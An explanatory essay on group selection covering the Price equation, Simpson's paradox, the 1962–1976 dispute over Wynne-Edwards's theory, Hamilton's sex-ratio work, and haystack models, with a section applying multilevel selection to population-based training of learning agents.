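# Individual and group fitness in evolving populations: the group selection dispute and the training of learning agents

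## Selection within groups and selection between groups

Group selection is natural selection that works through differences between groups of organisms rather than between the organisms within one group. Biologists turned to it to explain behaviour that helps a group but harms the individual that performs it. Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023), in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, give two standard cases. A meerkat standing guard warns its companions of a predator but is more likely to be eaten. A microbe uses its own resources to make siderophores, molecules that bind iron so that cells can take it up, and its neighbours use the iron as well.

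If selection acted only between individuals, altruistic behaviour could not evolve, because by definition it leaves the individual worse off. *Biological Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a group with many altruists may do better than a group with few. Selection between groups can therefore favour a trait that selection within groups acts against. Multilevel selection analysis adds up the effects at two or more levels. The same analysis applies in computing when engineers train many learning programs together, copy the ones that score well and discard the rest.

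### A public-goods game

Fitness is the number of copies or descendants an entity leaves. In an algorithm, fitness is the score that determines what the algorithm copies. Altruism is behaviour that raises others' fitness and lowers the actor's own. A free-rider shares in a benefit that others make sacrifices to provide, and contributes nothing itself.

A small game illustrates these terms. Ten individuals form a group, and each would leave 10 offspring if nobody cooperated. A cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to create 5 units, which the group splits equally among all ten members, including the cooperator. Each contribution therefore adds 0.5 to every member's fitness. On balance, contributing lowers the cooperator's own fitness by 0.5, however many others contribute, and raises the combined fitness of the other nine by 4.5.

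So each member does better by not contributing, but all do better if all contribute than if none do. Ten cooperators leave 14 offspring each (10 − 1 + 5), while ten free-riders leave 10 each. This kind of situation is called a social dilemma.

A cooperator gets back a share of its own contribution, which slightly complicates the definition of altruism. Jones and colleagues call altruism strong if a non-contributor that switched to contributing would lose fitness, and weak if it would not. Contributing in the game above is strong altruism. If a contribution created 15 units instead of 5, each cooperator would get back 1.5 units for the 1 it gave up, so contributing would leave it better off. There would then be no dilemma and no altruism in the sense used here, although a cooperator would still end up 1 unit behind every free-rider in its group.

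### Two groups

Now take two groups of ten. Group A has eight cooperators and group B has two. In group A the eight contributions give every member 4 units, and in group B the two contributions give every member 1 unit.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 13 | 10 | 12.4 on average |
| Offspring per free-rider | 14 | 11 | 11.6 on average |
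| Offspring of all cooperators | 104 | 20 | 124 |
| Offspring of the whole group | 132 | 108 | 240 |
| Share of cooperators before | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Share of cooperators after | 0.788 | 0.185 | 0.517 |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups because every free-rider leaves one more offspring than every cooperator in its group. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the phrase "subversion from within" for this process, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Yet the overall share of cooperators rises from 0.500 to 0.517, because group A, which had most of the cooperators, grew more than group B.

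Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every subgroup vanishes or reverses in the combined data. The textbook case is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley. Women had a lower admission rate than men overall, but the gap vanished within individual departments, because women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson drew the parallel with altruism in *Unto Others* (1998). Their example has two groups of 100, one with 20% altruists and the other with 80%, and altruism benefits only the other members of the altruist's group. The altruists' overall share rises from 50% to 51.6%, even though it falls within each group. *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang et al., 2009) later demonstrated the effect with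 microbes in artificially constructed groups.

Some authors object to calling this Simpson's paradox. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, argues that a third factor, the choice of department, explained the admissions gap at Berkeley. Women did not make departments selective by applying to them, whereas altruists do make their groups productive. Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, points out that an admissions gap can appear even when both departments admit the same number of people, but cooperators cannot gain overall unless their groups differ in output. If groups A and B left equally many offspring, the overall share of cooperators would be the average of 0.788 and 0.185, or about 0.487, and so would have fallen. The name still fits the numbers, but it should not be taken to mean that the cooperators' gain is a statistical illusion.

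### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that splits any such change into parts. He extended it in 1972 to populations divided into groups. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) gives the full derivation, which takes only a few lines for the case considered here.

Write *x* = 1 for a cooperator and *x* = 0 for a free-rider, and let *w* be an individual's number of offspring. A bar marks an average over the whole population, so x̄ is the overall share of cooperators and w̄ is mean fitness. E also stands for an average. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the share of cooperators among the offspring is E(wx) / w̄. Subtract the old share x̄ and multiply through by w̄:

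w̄ Δx̄ = E(wx) − w̄ x̄ = Cov(w, x)

The last step just applies the definition of covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Cooperators increase if they have more offspring than free-riders across the whole population.

Now sort the individuals into groups of equal size. Let *W* be the average fitness in a group and *X* its share of cooperators. Inside any one group, the average of *wx* equals *WX* plus the covariance of *w* and *x* among the members of that group. Taking the average over all groups, and again subtracting w̄ x̄, gives

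w̄ Δx̄ = Cov(W, X) + E[Cov(w, x) inside each group]

The term Cov(W, X) is between-group selection. It is positive when groups with more cooperators have higher average fitness. The other term is within-group selection, averaged over groups.

In the example, group A has an average fitness of 13.2 and a cooperator share of 0.8, and group B has 10.8 and 0.2. The overall means are 12 and 0.5. Group A is 1.2 above the mean in fitness and 0.3 above it in cooperation, and group B is equally far below on both, so the between-group covariance is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. A cooperator leaves one offspring fewer than a free-rider in the same group, and the variance of *x* within each group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-group covariance is −1 × 0.16 = −0.16. The two covariances add up to 0.20. Dividing by the mean fitness of 12 gives 0.0167, which matches the rise in the cooperator share from 0.500 to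 0.517.

Two simplifying assumptions are easy to remove. If groups differ in size, each must be weighted in proportion to its size. If offspring differ from their parents, the equation gains a further term, E(wΔx), which is the average over parents of a parent's fitness times the difference between that parent and its offspring. Gardner calls this the transmission part of the change, as distinct from selection.

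In *The Price Equation Program*, Frank (2018) treats whole groups as the parents, so any change in a group's composition counts as a difference between parent and offspring. Selection within groups therefore becomes the transmission term at the group level. Groups A and B have fitnesses of 1.1 and 0.9 relative to the mean. Selection between them contributes +0.03 and the changes inside them contribute −0.0133, so the total is again 0.0167.

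### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation is an accounting identity. It follows from the definitions of fitness, share and average, so no observation could contradict it. Matthijs van Veelen, an economist who works on the theory of cooperation, and his colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that this explanation is exactly what a child who does not yet know the game needs. He values the equation as a general definition of selection, and he grants that predicting change in a particular population takes a more mechanistic model.

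The definition does not specify what causes the change. Suppose there are two herds of ten zebras, one with eight fast animals and the other with two. A fast zebra leaves 12 offspring and a slow one 10, and no zebra affects how many offspring another leaves. The herd with more fast animals has the higher average fitness, so the between-group covariance is positive (0.18). Few people would call that group selection, since each animal would leave just as many offspring in the other herd.

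An alternative method, contextual analysis, avoids this result. It measures how much an individual's fitness depends on the make-up of its group when the individual's own trait is held fixed. This effect is zero for the zebras, and in the public-goods game it is 5 units for a move from a group of free-riders to a group of cooperators. Gardner rejects the method as a theory of group selection, arguing that the fitness it examines still belongs to individuals and not to groups. Both procedures are arithmetically correct, but they define group selection differently.

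Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, makes a related point with artificial data. He generated offspring numbers from a rule in which fitness rose with the square of a trait, with no linear effect, and then applied the Price equation in its usual form, which fits a straight line. The equation balanced, as it always does, but it returned a linear effect of 0.984 where the true value was 0. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, is far more sympathetic to the equation but also holds that such a decomposition only describes change until somebody adds assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Those assumptions are explicit in the public-goods game, because its rules state what each contribution does, but they rarely are in a field study.

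The equation also does not give the result of the next generation, which depends on how the 240 offspring in the example are grouped. If the two groups stay apart and keep growing, with each member still receiving 5 times its group's share of cooperators, the overall share of cooperators climbs to about 0.59 in the eighth generation. It then falls towards zero, because group A by then makes up nearly the whole population and free-riders have been gaining inside it all along. If the offspring instead mix and form new groups that all have the same share of cooperators, 0.517, selection has no difference between groups to act on, and the share drops in a single generation to 0.496, below where it began.

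### Relatedness as a share of variance

The result in the last example depended on how much the groups differed from one another. Relatedness, written *R*, measures this. In the theory of social evolution, it is a statistical quantity rather than a genealogical one, defined as how much more alike the members of a group are than random members of the population. Here it is the share of the trait's total variance that lies between groups.

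In the two-group example, the variance of *x* over all twenty individuals is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The group shares of 0.8 and 0.2 each lie 0.3 from the mean, so the variance between groups is 0.09. That gives R = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. The remaining 0.16 is variance within groups. (The between-group covariance was also 0.36, but only by coincidence: it was the 0.09 multiplied by 4, the amount by which average fitness in a group of cooperators exceeds that in a group of free-riders.)

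A more intuitive calculation gives the same figure. The average cooperator lives in a group where the share of cooperators, including itself, is 0.68. For the average free-rider, the share is 0.32, so the difference is 0.36. Gardner defines relatedness this second way, as the regression of the social partners' trait on the individual's own. The two definitions agree when the individual counts as one of its own partners. If it does not, the figure for groups of ten falls to 0.29. Authors use both conventions, so a value of *R* from one paper may not be comparable with one from another.

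When *R* = 0, every group has the same mix of types, so selection between groups has no effect. When *R* = 1, each group contains only one type, so free-riders have no cooperators to exploit and selection within groups stops. Groups of clones are the obvious example, but any process that groups individuals of the same type together raises *R*, whether or not they share recent ancestors. In this game, cooperators gain whenever *R* exceeds 1/5, which is what a contributor gives up divided by what the contribution creates.

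### Two meanings of group fitness

The calculation so far has defined a group's fitness as the average number of offspring its members leave. Fitness could instead be defined by how many new groups the group founds, as a bee colony does when it sends out swarms. Philosophers of biology call the approach that counts offspring individuals multilevel selection 1 (MLS1) and the approach that counts offspring groups multilevel selection 2 (MLS2).

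The two counts can give different results. The philosopher Samir Okasha imagines one group that produces twelve individuals organised into four groups of three, and another that produces twelve in three groups of four. The two parent groups are equally fit under MLS1, but the one with four daughter groups is fitter under MLS2.

Groups A and B belong to MLS1. If their 240 offspring mix and then settle into 24 new groups of ten, none of those groups descends from A or from B, so there are no daughter groups to count. Gildenhuys raises this point against Sober and Wilson. He argues that Darwinian individuals produce individuals that resemble them, while the groups in Sober and Wilson's model produce only organisms, which then disperse, so the analogy between a fit organism and a fit group fails. He prefers to describe the whole process as a trait that affects its bearers differently depending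 on who else is in their group. His objection is strong against anyone who imagines groups evolving as organisms do, but weaker against the calculation itself, since W in the Price equation is a well-defined group fitness even when groups leave no descendants.

Okasha and Bourrat disagree about whether MLS1 and MLS2 are two processes or two descriptions of one process. Okasha holds that they are two processes, and that one gave way to the other during the evolution of multicellular life, as loose clusters of cells became organisms that reproduce as wholes. Bourrat (2023) argues in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* that they are two descriptions, because a group consists only of its members and so cannot, in the long run, leave many descendant groups without also leaving many descendant individuals. He attributes any mismatch between the two counts to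 measuring them in different environments or over different periods. He allows an exception where one kind of group always founds two daughter groups and triples its number of members, while another founds three and only doubles its number. The first kind then leaves more individuals, and the second leaves more groups. This can continue only if groups of the first kind can grow without limit and groups of the second kind suffer no harm from getting ever smaller. Bourrat thinks species might come close to meeting these conditions, but hardly anything else would.

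Even Bourrat keeps the distinction for practical purposes. It is concrete in algorithm design, where the programmer has to specify whether the program counts copies of agents or copies of teams.

### Learning agents and the outer loop

Price thought that selection occurred well beyond biology. In *The Price Equation Since Price*, Mann (2025) retells his example of a shopper who picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. The apples in the basket have a higher average quality than those in the shop, so there has been selection on quality, though no apple has reproduced. A population of computer programs can undergo selection in the same sense.

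Most of the programs that matter here are reinforcement learners, or agents, which learn by trial and error. At each step an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. In most current systems a neural network turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make actions that led to high returns more likely. In the public-goods game the reward might be an agent's payoff for the round, and an agent that learned only from its own payoff would tend to learn not to contribute. The learning that one agent does during its training is called the inner loop.

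An outer loop periodically scores many such agents, replaces some of the low scorers with copies of high scorers, and makes small random changes, or mutations, to the copies. Mutations may affect the weights, the settings that govern learning, or even the reward that an agent learns from. The score serves as fitness and can differ from the reward. Much of the design work is choosing the two separately.

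Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to write natural selection and a range of learning algorithms in one form. Each change is a push in the direction that improves performance, rescaled by the curvature of the problem, plus a bias such as momentum, plus noise. When an outer loop selects agents and an inner loop trains them, an agent copied as a cooperator may learn to free-ride before the next scoring. This change in behavior counts in the equation's transmission term. Cooperation can therefore keep declining even while the outer loop selects for cooperators.

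The designer of an algorithm chooses the level at which selection acts by deciding whose score determines what the algorithm copies. Nobody makes that choice in nature. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* draws on animal husbandry, team sports and professional organisations to argue that selecting whole groups ties each member's success to the group's, which rewards members for cooperating and removes much of their incentive to compete with each other.

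Suppose the twenty individuals of the example are agents in two teams, and their fitnesses are scores. If the algorithm compares each agent only with its own teammates, free-riders outscore cooperators in both teams and replace them. If it compares the teams' average scores and overwrites team B with a copy of team A, the share of cooperators rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and team A's two free-riders are copied too. If it ranks all twenty agents together, the outcome depends on how many it copies. Team A's two free-riders rank first with 14, and its eight cooperators follow with 13. Copying only the top two therefore fills the population with free-riders, while keeping the top ten and copying each of them once again gives a cooperator share of 0.8. The designer could also score the population as a whole, but would then need several populations to choose between.

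## The dispute over group selection in wild animals, 1962 to 1976

Naturalists who watch wild animals have to work out whom a behaviour harms and whom it benefits, and for decades many did not try. Konrad Lorenz, Julian Huxley and others explained pecking orders, displays and harmless fights as good for the species, usually without asking how selection could have produced such a benefit. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), Vero Copner Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist at the University of Aberdeen, proposed that selection between groups had produced it.

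### Animals that limit their own numbers

Wynne-Edwards started from the observation that most animal populations stay fairly steady and seldom strip their food supply. He set out the idea for general readers in *Population Control in Animals* (Scientific American, 1964). He thought that animals that bred up to the limit of their food would damage their future supply, just as overfishing reduces later catches by leaving too few fish to breed.

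Competition for the food itself could not prevent this, since animals would begin to go hungry only after the damage was done. Wynne-Edwards therefore proposed that they compete for substitutes, such as a territory or a high social rank. These are limited in number, and an animal that fails to get one leaves or does not breed. The number of breeders then stops rising while food is still plentiful.

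The animals would also need some measure of how crowded they were. Wynne-Edwards thought this came from communal displays, which he named "epideictic displays". His examples included the dawn chorus of songbirds, the winter roosts of starlings, and leks, the arenas where male ruffs and sage grouse display to visiting females. A starling would learn how much food there was during the day and how many birds were sharing it in the evening, and would move elsewhere if there was too little food to go around. Males on a lek would stop after a certain number of matings, which would limit the number of broods.

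Such restraint is altruism in the sense used here, because a bird that ignored the crowding and bred anyway would leave more offspring than its neighbours. Wynne-Edwards recognised the problem and replied that groups without restraint ruin their food supply and die out, leaving their land to groups that show restraint. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who became one of his main critics, credited him with seeing that the theory needed selection between groups. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*, Maynard Smith recalled that most of his colleagues, apart from the population geneticists and a few others, had accepted the book entirely.

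### Roosts, leks and the missing information

One early objection was that birds could not judge crowding from the size of their gatherings, as the theory required. Braestrup (1963), in *The Functions of Communal Displays*, granted that a starling might sense whether its roost held 160,000 birds or 200,000. But to judge crowding, it would also need to know how large an area the birds had come from, and it would have little chance to learn this because most starlings go back to the same feeding ground every day. Bramblings fit the theory even less well. Several million may roost together in winter, but they follow the beech crop and change roosts from year to year and within a single winter, so they have no usual roost size for comparison.

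Leks posed a similar difficulty. A hen that loses her eggs to a predator often comes back to mate again, and the males cannot tell her from a hen that has not yet bred. A limit on matings would therefore prevent replacement broods as readily as surplus ones. Male ruffs also could not keep count of matings over a season, because exhausted dominant males give way to others. Wynne-Edwards had cited sage grouse hens that left a lek unmated. Braestrup checked the original field report and found that these hens had come late in the morning, when the males were leaving, and that other hens that failed to mate at the lek had mated elsewhere.

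Yet Braestrup did not object to group selection itself. Male ruffs that hold a place on the display ground, or lek, attack other males but tolerate white ones, which predators can easily see. He thought that white males helped the group by making the lek conspicuous, and that only selection between groups could explain why the other males tolerated them. This conclusion was premature, because a male that tolerates a white male may also gain if the white male draws more females.

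### Clutch size

David Lack, an ornithologist at Oxford, had an alternative explanation for the most obvious sign of restraint, which is that birds lay fewer eggs than they could. Parents can bring only so much food to the nest, so each chick in a larger brood gets less and is less likely to survive. Suppose that half the chicks survive in broods of four, 44% in broods of five and 34% in broods of six. The parents then raise 2.0, 2.2 and 2.04 survivors. A pair that stops at five leaves more descendants than neighbours with broods of four or six, so it isn't giving up offspring for the good of the flock. Lack therefore expected the most common brood size to be the one that produces the most surviving young per pair.

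If birds were limiting their broods for the group's sake, pairs with unusually large broods should raise more survivors than the rest. Christopher Perrins, working at Oxford, tested this by adding chicks to swifts' nests to make broods of four, where two or three is normal. Fewer young flew from these nests than from nests with three.

Lack's rule fitted other species less well. Great tits near Oxford laid between eight and nine eggs on average, but Mark Boyce and Perrins found in 1987 that clutches of twelve left the most surviving young. The rule in its simplest form was therefore wrong for these birds, but the likely reasons still concern individual fitness. Large broods do badly in poor years, and raising one may reduce a parent's chance of breeding again.

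Wynne-Edwards also had a different kind of evidence, from clutch size. *A Possible Factor in the Evolution*, a paper on the subject, summarises his view that clutches grow when a population is sparse and shrink when it is dense. He gave many examples. But Lack's theory predicts the same pattern, because parents in a sparse population have more food for each chick, so no number of examples could show which theory was right.

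Lack brought Maynard Smith to Oxford to discuss the book with him, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen and the geneticist Arthur Cain. According to the interview, all four agreed that the theory was interesting but false. Maynard Smith's own mathematical version, the haystack model of 1964, allowed selection between groups to work, but it required a high relatedness *R*, as when a single pregnant female founds each group. A roost of 200,000 starlings from many different flocks is very far from meeting that condition.

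### Williams's rule

The American biologist George C. Williams turned these objections into a general method in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He argued that biologists should call a trait an adaptation only when the evidence requires it, and should then attribute it to the lowest level of selection that can explain it. Under this rule, they would turn to selection between groups only when selection between individuals could not explain the trait.

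The rule rested on a distinction between what a trait does and what it evolved to do. A fox that walks through deep snow to a henhouse makes a path that saves it effort on later trips, but its paws did not evolve to clear snow. Williams applied the same reasoning to groups. The safety of a herd of fast deer is a by-product of each deer's own speed, as with the zebras in the previous section. This explanation would not work if some deer hung back and let themselves be caught while the others escaped, because hanging back would harm the deer that did it.

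In a retrospective for Prosocial World, David Sloan Wilson argues that Williams accepted the logic of group selection and denied only its strength. Wilson is a leading advocate of multilevel selection, but the passage he quotes supports him. Williams wrote that only selection between groups could scientifically explain adaptations for the group's benefit. He then said he would defend the thesis that such adaptations "do not, in fact, exist", though he did not count families as groups.

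That second claim is empirical, so parsimony cannot establish it. Preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well is not evidence that the other process is weak in nature. Williams needed a trait for which individual and group selection would produce different results.

### The sex-ratio test

He chose the sex ratio. In his history of the subject, Sober presents the proposal as a way to test hypotheses of group selection against those of individual selection.

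The prediction for individual selection goes back to the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and each female has 4 offspring. The 320 offspring have 20 fathers, so an average male has 16 offspring. A mother who produces sons will have four times as many grandchildren as one who produces the same number of daughters. Any inherited tendency to produce sons spreads, and it loses its advantage only when the sexes are equally common.

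The population does worse as a result. With 50 males and 50 females it produces only 200 offspring, though far fewer males could have fertilised all the females. If selection between groups controlled the sex ratio, groups that benefit from rapid growth should have a surplus of females. Williams looked at animals with reliable counts, including humans, fruit flies and livestock, and found ratios close to 1:1. He took this as strong evidence for individual selection.

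The next year Hamilton (1967) showed that the test had left out an important case. Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population, but in many small wasps and mites they do not. A few females lay their eggs on one host, such as a fly pupa. The young mate with each other there, and only the mated daughters leave to find new hosts. If a single female uses the host, her sons compete only with their brothers, so any sons beyond the few needed to fertilise their sisters are wasted. Hamilton calculated that when *n* females share a host, the "unbeatable" proportion of sons is (*n* − 1)/2*n*. This is zero for one female (in practice, the few sons needed), 1/4 for two and 1/3 for three, and it approaches Fisher's 1/2 as *n* grows.

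In the case of two females, each female's fitness is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilise, with brood size set to 1.

| | Partner produces 1/4 sons | Partner produces 1/2 sons |
|---|---|---|
| Female produces 1/4 sons | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Female produces 1/2 sons | 1.33 | 1.00 |

When a female who produces 1/4 sons shares a host with one who produces 1/2 sons, the second has the higher fitness, 1.33 to 1.17. But with either type of partner, a female does better by producing 1/4 sons than 1/2, so the 1/4 type spreads if pairing is random.

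The Price equation divides this result into two parts. If both types are equally common, pair at random and pass on their sex ratio exactly, selection between hosts contributes +0.063 in favour of the female-biased type and selection within hosts contributes −0.021. Hamilton made a similar point in an endnote. A "group-selectionist" would expect almost no sons, which gives the pair a combined fitness of 4, and a believer in all-out competition would expect 1/2 sons, which gives 2. The true solution gives 3, midway between them.

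Hamilton's evidence came from a survey of insects and mites. In the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, a typical brood of about fifteen contains one male, which usually mates with his sisters and dies before he is born. Bark beetles allow a comparison because some species mate before they leave the host where they grew up and others only afterwards. In *Poecilips gedeanus*, which mates before leaving, a survey found 21 males among 196 beetles. Species that mate after dispersing generally had equal numbers of males and females, even where one male mates with several females. The parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* adjusts the sex ratio of its offspring as it lays. In one experiment, the proportion of sons rose from 0.20 to 0.59 when females met other wasps on a host that already had eggs in it. This change was in the direction Hamilton predicted, but he conceded that 0.59 was far higher than his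 formulas allowed.

Surpluses of females do occur where small temporary groups contribute different numbers of mated females to the next generation. Frank (1986) later analysed sex ratios explicitly as conflicts between levels, including individuals within a group and groups within a population. In 1992 Williams accepted that selection among groups maintained the surplus of females. His test was good, but in 1966 he had mostly looked at species whose mating system allows little selection among groups.

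### Restrained fighting

Fights between animals of the same species had long been a favourite example of behaviour for the good of the species. Many male snakes wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together but do not strike an opponent that turns its unprotected side. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether selection between individuals could produce such restraint even in theory. (Price was the same George Price who had derived the equation.)

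They simulated contests in which each animal in turn could make a conventional move, make a dangerous move or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning was worth 60 points, retreating unhurt 0 and a serious injury −100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. Hawk always made dangerous moves. Mouse never did, and ran away from them. Bully attacked but backed down if the opponent hit back. Retaliator fought conventionally unless attacked, and then replied in kind. Prober-Retaliator did the same but occasionally tried a dangerous move to see whether the opponent would stand up to it. The computer ran 2,000 contests for every pairing, with these average payoffs against three of the five opponents:

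| | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 |

Each column shows what happens when nearly everyone plays one strategy. In a population of Mice, a rare Hawk scores 80 and the Mice score 29, so unconditional restraint cannot last. In a population of Hawks, Mouse and Bully both do better than Hawk. Among Retaliators, no other strategy does better, although Mouse does equally well. Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy like Retaliator evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that when most of a population follows it, no mutant strategy leaves more offspring. If Mice exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator takes over, but it also fights with restraint most of the time.

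A population of Retaliators averages 29 points a contest and a population of Hawks −19.5, so restraint also benefits the species, but the explanation does not rely on that benefit. Individuals hold back because escalation provokes retaliation and because a loser that escapes unhurt may find a mate later. The result depends on the numbers chosen. If each dangerous move has a 90% chance of causing injury, striking first is advantageous and Hawk becomes stable. Maynard Smith and Price therefore showed that individual selection could produce limited fighting, but they did not measure whether it had done so in snakes or deer. They did not rule out group selection, but expected it to be effective only in rather special circumstances.

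### The gene-centred consensus

Richard Dawkins brought this work together for a wide readership in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that bodies die and groups mix and dissolve, but genes survive as copies for many generations. He therefore asked whether a gene for a given trait leaves more copies than its rivals. A gene that makes a bird hold back from breeding leaves fewer copies than the alternative gene in the same flock, however much the flock benefits.

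By then Williams's book had become the standard authority. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, reviewing it in *Science*, had praised its case that Darwinian selection could explain evolution without group selection. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Show*, chose Williams's book as the only one from the later twentieth century that belongs beside the classics of the 1930s and 1940s. Even Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, call it a landmark, though they reject its conclusion about groups. According to Prosocial World, group selection survived in teaching mainly as an example of how not to think. Wynne-Edwards conceded the theoretical argument in 1978, then returned to group selection in a 1986 book.

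The critics had refuted the idea that a benefit to the group is enough to explain a trait, and had found better explanations for most of Wynne-Edwards's examples. They had not shown that social behaviour never limits numbers, which is a separate question from why the behaviour evolved. Matthiopoulos et al. (2005), in *Socially Induced Red Grouse Population Cycles Need Abrupt*, still treat changes in territory size as a possible cause of the rise and fall of red grouse populations. Von Schantz (1991), in *Territory economics and population stability*, examines such regulation entirely in terms of individual selection.

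Selection between groups also remained possible under the gene-centred view. A gene can leave more copies because the groups that contain it grow faster, as group A did in the previous section. Williams accepted one case of group selection in the wild. Male house mice with one copy of a gene variant called the *t* allele pass it to far more than half their offspring, but males with two copies of some versions are sterile. The allele is rarer in nature than its advantage in transmission would suggest. Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn attributed the shortfall to the extinction of small breeding groups in which every male was sterile.

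## Models in which groups form, grow and mix again

Wynne-Edwards argued that restrained groups outlast greedy ones, but he did not calculate how strong this effect would have to be. Maynard Smith (1964) attempted the calculation in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*. He accepted that behaviour helps to regulate animal numbers, and doubted only that selection between groups had produced this behaviour.

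### Mice in haystacks

Maynard Smith thought group selection needed three conditions, which the historical blog post *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012) quotes in full. Groups must stay reproductively isolated for a time, because selection eliminates restrained animals from any mixed group. One or a few founders must start each group, since otherwise no group would consist entirely of restrained animals. And a group that outgrows its food must not immediately spread into its neighbours' supply, or the restrained groups would lose the food they had saved.

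He built these conditions into an imaginary species of mouse that lives only in haystacks. Wilson describes the life cycle in his series for Prosocial World:

1. A single fertilised female settles in each haystack. She carries two copies of a gene and her mate has supplied two more, so four copies found the colony. Each copy is either docile or aggressive.
2. Her descendants breed inside the stack for several generations. If even one of the four founding copies was aggressive, the aggressive gene replaces the docile gene completely.
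3. A stack with four docile copies stays docile, and by the end of the season it contains more mice than the other stacks.
4. All the mice leave, mix and mate across the whole population. The fertilised females then settle in a new set of haystacks.

Docile mice therefore gain only from stacks that no aggressive gene has entered. Maynard Smith concluded that such stacks would rarely be common or productive enough to prevent aggression from winning. He thought Hamilton's theory of altruism between relatives more plausible, and coined the term "kin selection" to distinguish it from group selection.

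### Two founders per stack

A simplified version of the model shows where this conclusion comes from. Suppose two founders start each stack and each carries one copy of the gene, either altruistic or selfish. Let *p* be the frequency of altruists in the whole population. If founders pair at random, a share *p*² of the stacks is entirely altruistic. Every other stack is entirely selfish by the end of the season. An all-altruist stack sends out 1 + *K* migrants for each migrant from a selfish stack, so the altruists' new frequency is

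p′ = p²(1 + K) / (1 + Kp²)

This is larger than *p* only if *K* is larger than 1/*p*. When *p* = 0.1, only one stack in a hundred is all-altruist, and altruism spreads only if those stacks are more than 11 times as productive as the rest. The threshold falls to 3 times when *p* = 0.5 and to a little over 2 times when *p* = 0.9.

For any given *K*, the outcome depends on the starting frequency of altruists, *p*. With *K* = 4, the threshold is *p* = 0.25. Altruists starting at 0.30 rise to 0.33 after one season and 0.38 after two, while those starting at 0.20 fall to 0.17 and then 0.13. Altruism can therefore persist once it is common, but a new altruistic mutation would disappear because it starts out rare.

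Using two gene copies instead of four makes less difference than it might seem, because takeover is complete in the original model too. Every mouse that leaves a stack therefore carries two identical copies, and the four founding copies arrive as two matched pairs. Taylor and Wilson (1988), in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, summarise Maynard Smith's own result similarly, saying that if few females mated inside their stack before leaving, altruism needed a twofold advantage and had to be the more common type already.

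Mating inside the stack helps altruists because a docile female who mates with a docile brother founds another docile stack. If a share *m* of females mate inside their stack, a rare docile gene spreads in the simplified model when *m*(1 + *K*) is greater than 1. If docile stacks are 25% more productive than the others (*K* = 0.25), more than 80% of females must mate inside their stack for the gene to spread.

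### When takeover is only partial

This result depends on the assumption that one aggressive gene always takes over the stack. Wilson, writing for Prosocial World, objects that Maynard Smith decided the outcome in advance by making selection inside stacks as strong as it could be. The biologist Gregory Pollock made a similar complaint in 1989, arguing that if a single cheat always converts its group, selection between groups has to remove such groups as fast as mutation creates cheats. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* replies that Maynard Smith had tried to choose conditions that favoured group selection. He did let a single female found each stack, which is about as favourable as founding can be, but his assumption of complete takeover was just as unfavourable.

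Wilson instead gave altruism a fixed cost and benefit, which determine how fast the selfish gene spreads. In one of his illustrations, a haystack starts with one altruistic gene copy out of four. After ten generations the altruistic share has dropped to 8%, but the haystack has produced 40% more mice than an all-selfish one.

A rare altruistic gene would not spread with those figures. When the gene is rare and mating is random, it nearly always enters a stack as one copy in four. To spread, the stack's relative output multiplied by its final altruistic share must then be greater than 0.25, and 1.4 × 0.08 is 0.112. If the share had dropped only to 20%, the product would have been 0.28 and the gene would have spread. Altruism can therefore start from rarity when takeover is partial, but this depends on how much of the altruists' share survives until the mice leave.

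In Wilson's 1987 simulations, initially rare altruism could spread at moderate ratios of benefit to cost. Taylor and Wilson then derived the required ratio mathematically. In their model, an altruist gives its stack-mates a total benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself, just before everyone leaves, and altruism spreads if *bR* > *c*. Their *R* is the relatedness between two different mice, so it excludes the altruist's relatedness to itself. If the mice leave after one generation, stack-mates are full siblings and *R* is 1/2, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. With two generations and broods of five, *R* is 0.55 and the benefit must be more than about 1.8 times the cost. The frequency of altruism also rose steeply at about that ratio in Wilson's simulations. If half the females mated before leaving, the ratio fell to 1.4.

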